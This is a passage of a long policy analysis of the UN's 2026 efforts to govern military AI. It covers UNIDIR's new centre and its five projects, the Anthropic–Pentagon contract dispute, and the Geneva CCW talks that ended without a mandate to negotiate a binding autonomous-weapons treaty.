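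The Associated Press reported Geiss's statement that all five major nuclear powers have paid for the centre, but gave no amounts. If he is right, the group of donors has widened. UNIDIR's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024) acknowledges nine governments and Microsoft as funders of the programme that then ran the institute's AI work. France and Britain were among them. The United States, Russia and China were not, though they may have paid into the general budget that also supported the programme. A contribution shows that a government wants to take part in the discussions. It is weak evidence that the government will accept limits, since Washington and Moscow both voted against the 2025 UN text on AI in nuclear command.

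Much of the centre's work began before the centre existed. The Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) dates from 2024 and brings together people from governments, companies and universities. UNIDIR (2026) describes it as a multi-year project launched with Microsoft's support. The institute based the programme of its first global conference on AI and security, in March 2025, on RAISE's work. One of its partners in RAISE is a centre at Tsinghua University, where Geiss gave his lecture in the summer. UNIDIR also runs the AI Policy Portal, a public website that collects governments' AI policies, where a diplomat can look up what a neighbouring country has said about military AI.

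### Five projects, not one agenda

UN News had described the company guidelines, the lexicon and the work on armed groups as part of the forum's agenda. The company guidelines cannot have been part of it, because UNIDIR (2026) launched that project with the UN human rights office at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February, more than eight months before the forum opened. In June, Giacomo Persi Paoli, who headed UNIDIR's technology programme, had already listed the lexicon among the centre's planned outputs. The work on armed groups has its own partners. The Associated Press and the Spanish text were therefore right to treat the three as separate projects. Members of the forum may well discuss all of them, which could explain why the UN News writer merged them.

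| Project | Partners | Date | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | UN human rights office | Launched in February 2026, consultations in the week of 20 October | Voluntary guidelines for industry |
| National-strategy guidelines | None announced | Published 19 October | Advice for governments |
| Forum | Switzerland and Pakistan | Due to open 22 October | Regular discussion and advice to the centre |
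| Lexicon | None announced | Due to start 23 October | Shared explanations of disputed terms |
| Misuse by armed groups | UNITAR and Austria | Announced 20 October | Proposals for prevention |

### What the forum can do

The centre's page explains the forum only somewhat more clearly than Geiss did. UNIDIR's staff lead and manage the centre, an advisory council gives expert input, and the forum is the "consultative" part, open to governments, companies, international organisations, academics and civil society groups that commit to taking part. Its members can therefore suggest research topics to UNIDIR and criticise its drafts, but they can't adopt rules. UNIDIR has not announced whether they need to reach common positions or how they will do so.

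Switzerland and Pakistan had supported the forum since before it was created. UNIDIR (2026) invited diplomats to a breakfast briefing with officials from both countries on the day the centre opened, and the agenda included how to join the forum. The pairing is useful because it brings together Switzerland, which hosts the UN in Geneva and has a long record of convening talks on the law of war, and Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and was the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, in 2013.

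The forum seems to have opened on schedule, but almost nothing about it is public. Daryo's *UN Institute Launches Platform for AI and International Security Discussions*, a short machine-translated summary of a report on the Kazakh site Ratel.kz, dated 25 October, says that UNIDIR had launched the platform, but not who came or what they discussed. On 18 November UNIDIR (2026) announced an event to review the centre's progress after six months and to present "opportunities for engagement", so it was evidently still looking for participants.

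A good forum could help people who rarely meet share what they know. A software company knows how often its program mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher in snow, and an officer knows how many seconds reviewers get for each proposal. The error rate in the field depends on both. But the company is unlikely to share its figures in front of competitors, and the officer will say little in front of Russian and Chinese diplomats. In February UNIDIR dealt with a milder form of this problem by holding its industry roundtable behind closed doors, under a rule that lets participants use what they hear without revealing who said it.

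Governments may also create a body of their own. They held the first informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June, and Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) says these could be the start of a permanent, consolidated forum between states. The article predicts difficulties because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make norms together. Governments could negotiate in such a body, which they can't do in UNIDIR's forum, but UNIDIR's forum would still include the companies.

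### What "autonomy" means

SIPRI found in its 2026 yearbook that many international talks on AI and security were still mostly about agreeing on terms and identifying concerns, and had not reached concrete measures. The Spanish UN text gives "autonomy" as an example of a word that everyone seems to understand but governments use differently.

A drone that searches a valley for tanks for 20 minutes and attacks any it finds is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, even if its crew can call it back by radio.

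China proposed a much narrower test in a 2018 working paper for the talks in Geneva, which listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. The weapon must be lethal, involve no people at any point in its use, and be impossible to stop once started. It must also kill regardless of conditions or targets, and be able to learn and extend its own abilities beyond what people expect. The tank-hunting drone lacks most of these characteristics, as does probably every weapon now in service.

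Both governments could therefore sign a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" while disagreeing about nearly every weapon it might cover. A careful negotiator will see this and refuse to discuss the ban until everyone agrees on a definition. Other delegations will refuse to agree on a definition until they know what the ban will forbid, because the definition determines which of their own weapons they would lose. Talks can stall this way for years even if everyone is acting in good faith.

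A lexicon could show the meanings side by side, with examples of weapons that fall under each. Negotiators could then replace the word with a description, such as a weapon that picks its own target after launch or one that nobody can call back. They could agree on a rule for one kind of weapon and leave the other for later. UNIDIR has some experience with this because it already maintains a lexicon for outer space security.

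Translation adds to the confusion. The Spanish text also lists *seguridad* among the disputed terms. The word can mean safety (a drone does not crash by accident) or security (an enemy cannot hack it). Chinese also uses one word, *anquan*, for both. If an American delegate proposes a clause on "AI safety", a colleague reading it in Spanish or Chinese may think it is about cyberattacks.

Better definitions won't help where a government has chosen an odd one for a reason. China's definition lets it support a ban that would barely restrict it, and a lexicon would make this easier to see without making Beijing want to change the definition. Too much clarity is also a risk, because diplomats often reach agreement by picking a phrase that each side can read in its own way, such as "appropriate levels of human judgment". If UNIDIR's lexicon spelled out that some states think this phrase requires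 a person to approve each target and others do not, a few of them might withdraw their support.

The lexicon project was due to start on Friday 23 October. Its results so far are not public.

### Advice for governments

The guidelines for national strategies were the only one of the five projects with a finished text by the day of the briefing. UNIDIR published *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026), by Maria Belen Lopez Conte, who also wrote its study of agentic AI, on 19 October. The guidelines cover technical, legal and political questions that a government should settle when it plans for AI in security and defence.

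UNIDIR had worked on the guidelines for at least two years. When it drafted them, most national AI policies left out defence or barely mentioned it, and only a handful had a section on it, according to UNIDIR's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*. The UN Secretary-General had urged every member state to develop a strategy on the responsible use of AI. A small defence ministry with no AI specialists could hardly write one alone, and might otherwise copy a larger ally's strategy or take advice from the company trying to sell it software.

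A government can order its own armed forces to follow a strategy it adopts, so this modest document might affect practice sooner than the forum. A strategy could limit how many proposed targets each reviewer handles in a day, or require software to record how long the reviewer looked at each one. It could bar the ministry from buying a program unless the seller disclosed its error rates. Published strategies would also let neighbouring countries see what an army plans to automate, although the most sensitive parts would stay secret.

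The same advice can speed up the spread of military AI. A ministry that learns how to organise its data, train its staff and write a contract will find it easier to buy targeting software. Supporters would answer that the ministry will probably buy the software anyway, and that an army with a plan is less dangerous than one that improvises. That seems right for countries already planning to buy such software, but it is less obvious for those that had no intention of doing so.

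### Keeping the tools from armed groups

UNIDIR, Austria and the UN Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR), which trains diplomats and officials, have announced a study of ways to prevent armed groups from misusing AI without restricting its peaceful uses. According to the UN text carried by Radio Santa Fe, existing controls are a poor fit because governments designed them to monitor equipment and sensitive technology, and they hardly reach digital tools that anyone can get.

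Export controls are harder to apply to AI models than to missile engines, which customs officers can inspect at the border. An AI model is a file, and once its developer has published it, thousands of people may have copies within a day, so there is no longer an exporter whose licence officials could refuse. Most export control regimes also exempt software that is already in the public domain, because officials could not enforce controls on it and the controls would hamper ordinary research.

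UNIDIR had been working towards this project for at least a year. *Artificial intelligence proliferation* (2025) describes an event on 28 October 2025 at which UNIDIR argued that people had thought about the spread of AI to armed groups mainly in terms of autonomous weapons, and had paid less attention to other uses. Geiss said in October 2026 that armed groups already use AI for planning and logistics, which are among those other uses. For example, a group could ask a chatbot for the safest road through a mountain range without having any autonomous weapons.

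It is also the hardest part to prevent, because an aid agency may ask for the same road on the same day in nearly the same words. A company can close an account that belongs to a known member of an armed group, or watch for a series of questions that together look like an attack plan, but a user can avoid both measures by running a published model on a private computer. Controls on physical parts may work better, because a program that recognises vehicles is harmless until someone connects it to a drone and an explosive, and detonators are easier to trace than downloaded software.

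A 2004 Security Council resolution sets a demanding legal precedent by obliging every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-State actors. No such duty exists for military AI, and the work with Austria and UNITAR won't create one. Given what UNITAR does, that work is more likely to lead to training for border police and prosecutors.

### The framework for companies

UNIDIR's work with industry began before the October briefing, though reports of the briefing could suggest that it had just started. In February, in A Coruña, UNIDIR launched the effort to write the framework. It said at the time that it was launching the framework itself, and described what it "sets out" as if the text were complete. But its page on the project calls the framework "proposed" and describes most of it in the future tense, and Geiss told reporters in October that the institute was still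 developing it.

UNIDIR does not appear to have published any draft provisions, but the page lists the points where UNIDIR thinks a company's decisions matter: design, data, testing, and maintenance and support after delivery. A program that looks for missile launchers in drone video can illustrate what a guideline might require at each point.

At the **design** stage, engineers decide what the officer will see. They can show a bare score of 94 per cent, or the picture, the features that produced the score and the reasons for doubt. They also decide whether rejecting a proposal takes more effort than approving it. Geiss said in A Coruña that well-governed military AI could reduce harm to civilians, partly by "highlighting uncertainty". Engineers have to build that feature into the screen.

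Data problems are harder for the buyer to see. A company that trained its program on launchers in deserts should say so before an army uses it in a forest. It could also record when someone last checked each building in a target database. That date would have given American staff a reason to look again at the school in Minab.

Testing should include the people who will use the program. A model that identifies 95 per cent of launchers in a laboratory may do worse when a tired reviewer has 72 seconds for each proposal, and the company could measure this before the sale. Many states are also legally required to review new weapons before using them, and their lawyers can't do that properly without the company's test results.

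After delivery, the program will encounter weather, vehicles and camouflage that its developers never saw. The soldiers who noticed an algorithm failing as the weather changed had developers on hand to fix it. A guideline on **maintenance** could require a company that learns of such a fault from one customer to warn its other customers, even if doing so is embarrassing.

These examples go beyond anything UNIDIR has announced, but they show that a guideline could directly affect the margin for human judgment, because a reviewer depends on the manufacturer for several necessary things, such as evidence and an understanding of the system's errors.

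### Humanitarian law and business principles

UNIDIR wants to base the framework on international law and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Humanitarian law binds states and organised armed groups, and it can also apply to businesspeople who knowingly help to commit war crimes. In 1946 a British military court convicted two men whose firm had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz. But humanitarian law offers little guidance to an engineer who is choosing a screen layout and is not knowingly aiding a crime.

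The Guiding Principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, fill part of that gap. Under them, a company should find out what harm its activities and products may do to people, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked, and report on it. If a customer causes the harm, the company should use whatever influence it has, and consider ending the relationship if it has too little. In armed conflict, companies should also respect humanitarian law.

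UNIDIR knows weapons and the diplomats who argue about them, while the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) has years of experience applying the principles to technology companies through a project called B-Tech. The two offices held the February roundtable together. OHCHR has no more power than UNIDIR to punish a company that ignores the result.

The principles don't transfer easily to weapons. A clothing company that finds its supplier endangering workers knows it has found a harm to prevent. But a company that sells targeting software expects its product to help kill people, and much of that killing is lawful in war. The framework will have to specify which deaths should lead the company to act, and that depends on facts the company will rarely have, such as who was in the building and what the commander knew. Its software may also run on a classified network where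 its engineers can't see how the customer uses it, so the company may be unable to fulfill its duty to check whether its precautions work unless the contract gives it some access.

UNIDIR names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors to the guidelines and adds that others preferred not to be listed. According to ABC News, the October consultations were to include defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors. Their knowledge is indispensable because engineers must be able to follow the guidelines. But Microsoft, which has paid for UNIDIR's technology programme and supported RAISE, is helping to write rules for an industry in which it sells cloud services to armed forces. Anonymous contributors make it even harder for outsiders to tell whose interests shaped a clause. UNIDIR could address much of this by publishing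 the drafts and the comments on them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the United States in early 2026, the AI company Anthropic wanted limits on the military use of its model, Claude, and its customer wanted them removed. Discussions of voluntary rules usually assume the opposite, that companies want to go further than the public would like.

Anthropic had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude had powered Maven's language functions. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, which barred mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons.

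Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable. Anthropic's case was also supported by the fact that no treaty or American law bans fully autonomous weapons as such, so a contract for any lawful use could permit them.

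The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using Claude for either purpose, and that a private company should not dictate how the military operates. The second point is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the armed forces, but none of them chose Amodei. A commander also has reason to worry that the software's maker might dispute, in the middle of a campaign, whether a use falls under an exception. If the Pentagon had no plans for either use, the dispute was more about who decides how the military can use Claude than about weapons.

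On 27 February Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage American systems. He had earlier threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel the company to cooperate. atoms.dev's *AI in Government Networks National Security* (2026) recounts that within hours OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The bombing of Iran began the next day.

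OpenAI said that its agreement also contained limits. The wording it published bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit depends heavily on department policy, and the directive in force required only "appropriate" human judgment. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules as they then stood, so a later, looser policy would not weaken it. Anthropic had wanted to add its own limit to the government's, while OpenAI accepted the government's and relied on technical safeguards and its own staff for the rest.

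Anthropic sued in March, and on 26 March a federal judge in California suspended the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies. Both rulings were interim, and later ones may have changed Anthropic's position.

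The episode is a problem for anyone who relies on voluntary guidelines. Anthropic kept to its rule, as companies are supposed to do under such guidelines, and lost the customer. The customer found other suppliers within hours, and the army's use of AI in targeting did not slow down.

The rule still had some value, because the refusal forced the Pentagon to state publicly that it did not want AI to run weapons without people, and OpenAI to publish part of its contract. But a company can only withhold its own product. If every capable supplier had insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon would have had to negotiate, and a shared framework is one way for suppliers to agree on a limit. Each supplier would still be tempted to drop the limit to win a large contract, and competition law in many countries restricts agreements between rivals not to sell. Not everyone would welcome an industry that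 could overrule an elected government, even for a good cause.

### Whether voluntary guidelines can work

One advantage of voluntary rules is that they are achievable. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), both then at UNIDIR, count both hard law and soft law among the tools for governing military AI. Hard law carries legal force, while soft law consists of guidelines and processes that shape behaviour without strict mandates or enforcement. Soft law is also quick to change. A treaty clause drafted in 2022 to cover targeting software would not have covered language models.

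Voluntary standards sometimes lead to binding requirements. Lawmakers in France, Germany and the European Union drew on the Guiding Principles when they required large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers. Private security companies provide a closer parallel. After contractors killed civilians in Iraq, Switzerland helped produce a voluntary code of conduct, which companies began signing in 2010. The US State Department later made membership of the association that oversees the code a condition of bidding for its main contract to guard diplomats.

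Companies also sometimes enforce their own rules. Microsoft's terms of service forbade mass surveillance of civilians, and in September 2025 it cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. It did so only after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to a competitor.

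The lack of enforcement matters most when such rules become expensive to follow. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025, when military demand was growing. No regulator could object, because Google had made the promise only to the public. UNIDIR's framework is even looser in one respect, because a company can help write it without endorsing it. Guidelines that few follow may also do harm. A manufacturer can cite its part in a UN project when a customer or a parliament asks about safety, and a government can cite the same project as a reason to put off legislation.

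Armies could provide most of the missing enforcement through their contracts. UNIDIR says the framework should show governments what responsible procurement looks like, and a defence ministry could copy the framework's provisions into a tender, demand the test results and refuse to pay without them. This would work for a ministry that wants careful suppliers, but it would not have helped Anthropic, whose customer was using its buying power to remove a limit.

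## The UN talks on a treaty on autonomous weapons

A government can drop a company that follows voluntary guidelines too strictly and hire another, but a treaty would bind the government itself. In the early hours of 21 November 2026, a month after Geiss's briefing, a UN conference in Geneva declined to open negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons. The member states agreed to work for two more years on "an instrument", but did not decide whether it will have legal force.

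### How one state can stop the others

The conference brought together the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its restrictions are in five protocols, on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and lasers meant to blind people. Each protocol binds only the states that have joined it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a sixth. A sixth protocol would apply only in armed conflict, so it wouldn't cover police use of such weapons against rioters.

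CCW members decide by consensus, so a text passes if nobody formally objects. A government that dislikes a text can stay silent, but one that objects can block it even if the other 127 are in favour. Løvold (2026) points out in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that many international bodies can settle at least their procedural disputes by majority vote, but the CCW cannot. Løvold quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus began as an aspiration and has become "a requirement without which action is impossible".

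If a government opposes a protocol but lets it pass and doesn't join, the protocol still affects it. Other governments and arms buyers start to treat the protocol as the normal standard. If enough states follow a rule because they consider it law, it can also become customary law, which binds non-members too. Türkiye was worried about this on 4 September, when the CCW's expert group was finishing a report on autonomous weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate put on record that Türkiye did not accept the word "must" in the text as evidence of settled customary law.

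Consensus also has an advantage for treaty supporters, because a protocol that passes is more likely to include the major military powers. The United States, Russia and China all joined the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before any army had used such lasers widely. However, Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, states that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its members did agree a protocol in 2003, but it mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

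### Thirteen years of talks and a missed deadline

CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. At the 2021 Review Conference, treaty supporters failed to get negotiations started, and the group received a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the members asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same text as governments that opposed one. The group then met for 30 days over three years. The CCW's 2025 annual meeting, which scheduled the group's final sessions, took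 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

In July 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to conclude, by 2026, a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law. He repeated the deadline that October in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Guterres could not impose a deadline on the CCW. By March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, had said that states would realistically miss the deadline, ThePrint reported.

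Guterres and Spoljaric issued their second appeal on 25 August 2026, six days before the group's last session. Their "moral red line", the autonomous targeting of humans by machines, does not cover all autonomous weapons. It would rule out a drone that searches a town for soldiers but not a gun that automatically shoots down missiles.

### What the experts agreed in September

The group adopted its final report on Friday 4 September. That afternoon In den Bosch "stopped the clock" and called delegates back for the evening. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic convention that lets talks continue after their time has officially run out.

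The talks' main achievement was a shared description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, called a "working characterization". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, described a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The September version also depends on what a weapon "is capable of". In den Bosch explained that the group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or main function but had not adopted them. Under such a definition, a manufacturer could exclude a drone by calling it a reconnaissance aircraft, even if its software could find and attack a vehicle alone.

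In den Bosch also distinguished targets that people have chosen from targets that a machine finds. Officers who pick out a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it have chosen the targets. If they instead tell a drone to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the drone selects the individual tanks and the definition covers it. By the same reasoning, a drone that can only follow the tank its pilot marked on a screen seems to fall outside the definition.

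China joined the consensus, although its own 2018 criteria would probably exclude every weapon now in service. The agreement is therefore progress, but it was easier to reach because no rules yet depend on it. Türkiye stressed that the text was only a description and did not prejudge later understandings. A government that accepts a definition for discussion may contest it again once a ban based on it would cover its own drones.

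The report also affirms that humanitarian law applies, that control and human judgment are necessary to comply with it, and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records several governments' disappointment with the report. Brazil and Norway regretted that the group had dropped the requirements for weapons to be reliable and predictable and for their behaviour to be traceable. Brazil added that the text no longer recognised what Brazil considers an existing legal ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Ireland regretted the loss of references to ethics and to new legal reviews after a weapon has changed. Norway had wanted a person to authorise any significant change to a weapon's mission or targets.

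Suppose military lawyers approve a drone that recognises tanks, and a later software update enables it to recognise trucks as well. Because civilians drive trucks, the lawyers might reach a different conclusion about the new version, but the group removed the provision that called for the army to consult them again. The group also removed the words "reliable" and "predictable". Geiss told journalists in October that these two qualities depend on companies' design choices.

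Austria said that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, but did not name the delegations. *The Washington Post* named the United States and Russia in an article of 26 September. According to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that article, American and Russian representatives had a number of safeguards removed. The *Post* cited three people familiar with the negotiations and documents it had seen. At the preparatory meeting, the United States gave a milder explanation, that the group had lacked time to agree on some issues, including when states should review a modified weapon. The two accounts could both be true, because a delegation can object to a paragraph until time runs out.

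Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described the report as significantly watered down, but said it left options open for November. In den Bosch called the report a "monumental result" and reminded delegates that they had all made concessions.

### The Review Conference, 16 to 21 November

The Review Conference had only five days, and a dispute over the European Union took up part of the first. The EU takes part in CCW meetings as an observer and regularly uses its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. On 12 and 13 November, Russia insisted at two smaller CCW meetings that observers speak only in one block at the end of the day, and only in a "non-politicised manner". If any member complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole block was to stop. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what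 observers say, and the United States also objected to the conditions. Neither meeting adopted an agenda, according to Løvold.

On Monday 16 November, Russia also blocked the agenda of the Review Conference, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Discussion of autonomous weapons still began that week, much of it behind closed doors.

Delegates had a proposal before them to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish within a year, and about a dozen states supported that faster timetable. The 2028 proposal had much broader support, though the published counts measure slightly different things:

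- In November 2025, 46 countries said the group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*, by the international campaign for a treaty.
- By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 that were ready to negotiate on that basis, including 66 CCW members, just over half the membership.
- Halfway through the conference, the campaign's count of states supporting a binding instrument had reached 98, as the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* announced.

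Independent reports give similar figures for November. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swissinfo report that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban, and Bot Mutiny repeats *The Guardian*'s count of more than 100 countries in favour of a new law. If all 98 countries on the campaign's list were CCW members, they would make up 77 per cent of the membership, enough to win a vote in most organisations.

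The fullest account of what happened next comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of the details come from delegates talking in the corridors. The sequence of texts is as follows:

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
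|---|---|---|
| Original proposal | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
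| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

The "framework protocol" puzzled delegates, because the CCW is already a framework to which states add protocols. During the night, before the last round of objections, supporters gave up the guarantee of a binding result. According to Løvold, Russia then reportedly rejected the word "negotiate" as well as "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The session ended shortly before 5 a.m.

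There is strong evidence that Russia was responsible for the final changes. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also attributes the outcome to Russia's refusal. The American role is less clear. Løvold describes the United States and Russia as gradually weakening the text together, and Swissinfo names the United States among the opponents of a specific negotiating mandate. But Løvold attributes none of the last objections to the United States, so it is uncertain whether it would have blocked the 2:00 text on its own.

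### What "elaborate an instrument" allows

The weak wording doesn't rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states completed that treaty in 2024. CCW members also had a mandate for only an "instrument" when they began negotiating on unexploded munitions in 2002, and a year later they agreed on a binding protocol.

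The group's own history is a less hopeful comparison, because an earlier mandate also used the word "elaborate". From 2021 the group had to elaborate possible measures, after 2023 it had to formulate elements of an instrument, and now it has to produce the instrument itself. Each mandate has gone a little further than the last, but the members will again need consensus to adopt any text in 2028, and once more to make it binding. Russia or the United States could therefore take part for two years and still refuse to agree at the end.

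Officials and campaigners disagreed about the result. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), negotiators described it as better than nothing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but also said the glass was half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, thought that states had only postponed the problem by two years. Both views are defensible, because the members have agreed to start drafting but none has promised to be bound by the text.

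### Why some governments resist

At the September meeting, Russia said that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it sees no convincing argument for further restrictions or bans. It also said autonomous weapons have large advantages that could reduce harm. Russia accepts that people must control such weapons, but wants each state to decide how.

In its September statement, the United States asked for a mandate lasting several years, more sessions each year, and smaller groups for legal and technical questions. It did not argue against a treaty. It wanted the work to clarify how existing rules apply, and suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they follow those rules. This position fits the Pentagon's directive, which requires "appropriate" human judgment and leaves commanders to decide what that means.

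India warned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research, said that countries face different "security realities", and asked for enough time to keep deliberating. It has two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, and could be at a disadvantage if only some of the three obeyed a treaty. Israel said very little, but its delegate emphasised that the expert report did not prejudge the nature of any outcome and offered to continue the discussion under whatever mandate the members chose.

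Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, rejected a binding treaty most clearly. On 4 September its delegate said the group's work should neither lead to nor serve as the basis for a binding instrument. The delegate also objected to reading "control" as constant direct human control, and to any duty to share source code or training data. The last objection is partly commercial, because a treaty that required buyers or inspectors to examine a drone's software could expose a manufacturer's trade secrets.

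### The case for binding rules

Supporters of a treaty agree with Russia that humanitarian law already applies, but they think it leaves too much open to interpretation. The law requires commanders to take feasible precautions, for example, but sets no limit on how long a drone may search for targets by itself. One army might allow 20 minutes and another a week, and each could claim to comply. Austria told the September meeting that it wanted legal clarity to avoid a "myriad" of national interpretations. New Zealand argued that a treaty would create common obligations and last longer than a policy.

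The ICRC wants states to put its proposed bans into a new protocol. Its delegate was impatient with the idea of further preparation. The delegate listed a dozen ways of saying that the expert group had finished its task and concluded that the group now had an ex-mandate, apparently a reference to Monty Python's dead parrot sketch.

Both sides have a case on timing. The American request for more sessions is reasonable, because thirty days of formal meetings in three years is not much for a subject this technical. But governments can do technical work while they negotiate. Norway pointed out that experts had supported the CCW's negotiations on unexploded munitions in the same way. Austria argued that another mandate limited to discussion would not settle the questions left from September, and wanted states to work towards a concrete outcome.

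Waiting also makes a ban harder to achieve, because armies will find it much harder to accept once they have bought thousands of autonomous drones and trained their soldiers to depend on them. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers was easier because armies had little to give up.

### A treaty without the main military powers

Singapore raised a more practical objection in September. It called a binding instrument the gold standard that many countries want, but warned that one without the states most capable of building autonomous weapons would "hardly be considered effective". If Russia and the United States stayed out, a treaty would not change how Russia fights in Ukraine or how the United States fights Iran.

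Some supporters answer that states outside a treaty often change their behaviour anyway. Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process outside the CCW, modelled partly on the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Consensus in the CCW had produced only limited rules on mines in 1996. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty, but legal exports of such mines almost stopped, members destroyed tens of millions of them, and for many years the United States hardly used any.

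The mine ban also shows the limits of this approach. Russia has laid anti-personnel mines across large parts of Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since decided to leave the treaty because they fear a Russian attack. They concluded that it was too dangerous to be bound by a ban when Russia was not, which is similar to India's point about different security realities.

Autonomous weapons are also harder to stigmatise than mines, because pressure on states outside a treaty depends on evidence of what they did. Deminers can dig up a mine and photograph it, but the wreck of a drone may not show whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

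A treaty among willing states could still affect the arms trade. If it barred members from buying or selling drones that hunt people, manufacturers in non-member states would lose those customers and might develop versions that complied. Companies in member states would face national law instead of voluntary guidelines. The effect would depend on which states joined, and a treaty among 98 countries with small defence budgets would exert little pressure.

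States could also use a vote in the UN General Assembly to start negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty or to adopt one, an option between consensus and a treaty among like-minded states. The vote couldn't force any state to sign. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that needed consensus. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia, China and India abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020.

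South Africa supports a negotiating mandate but warned in September that moving the talks out of Geneva could deepen divisions. Russia, which has a veto in the CCW, calls it the best place for the subject and says other forums are counterproductive.

### The General Assembly and REAIM

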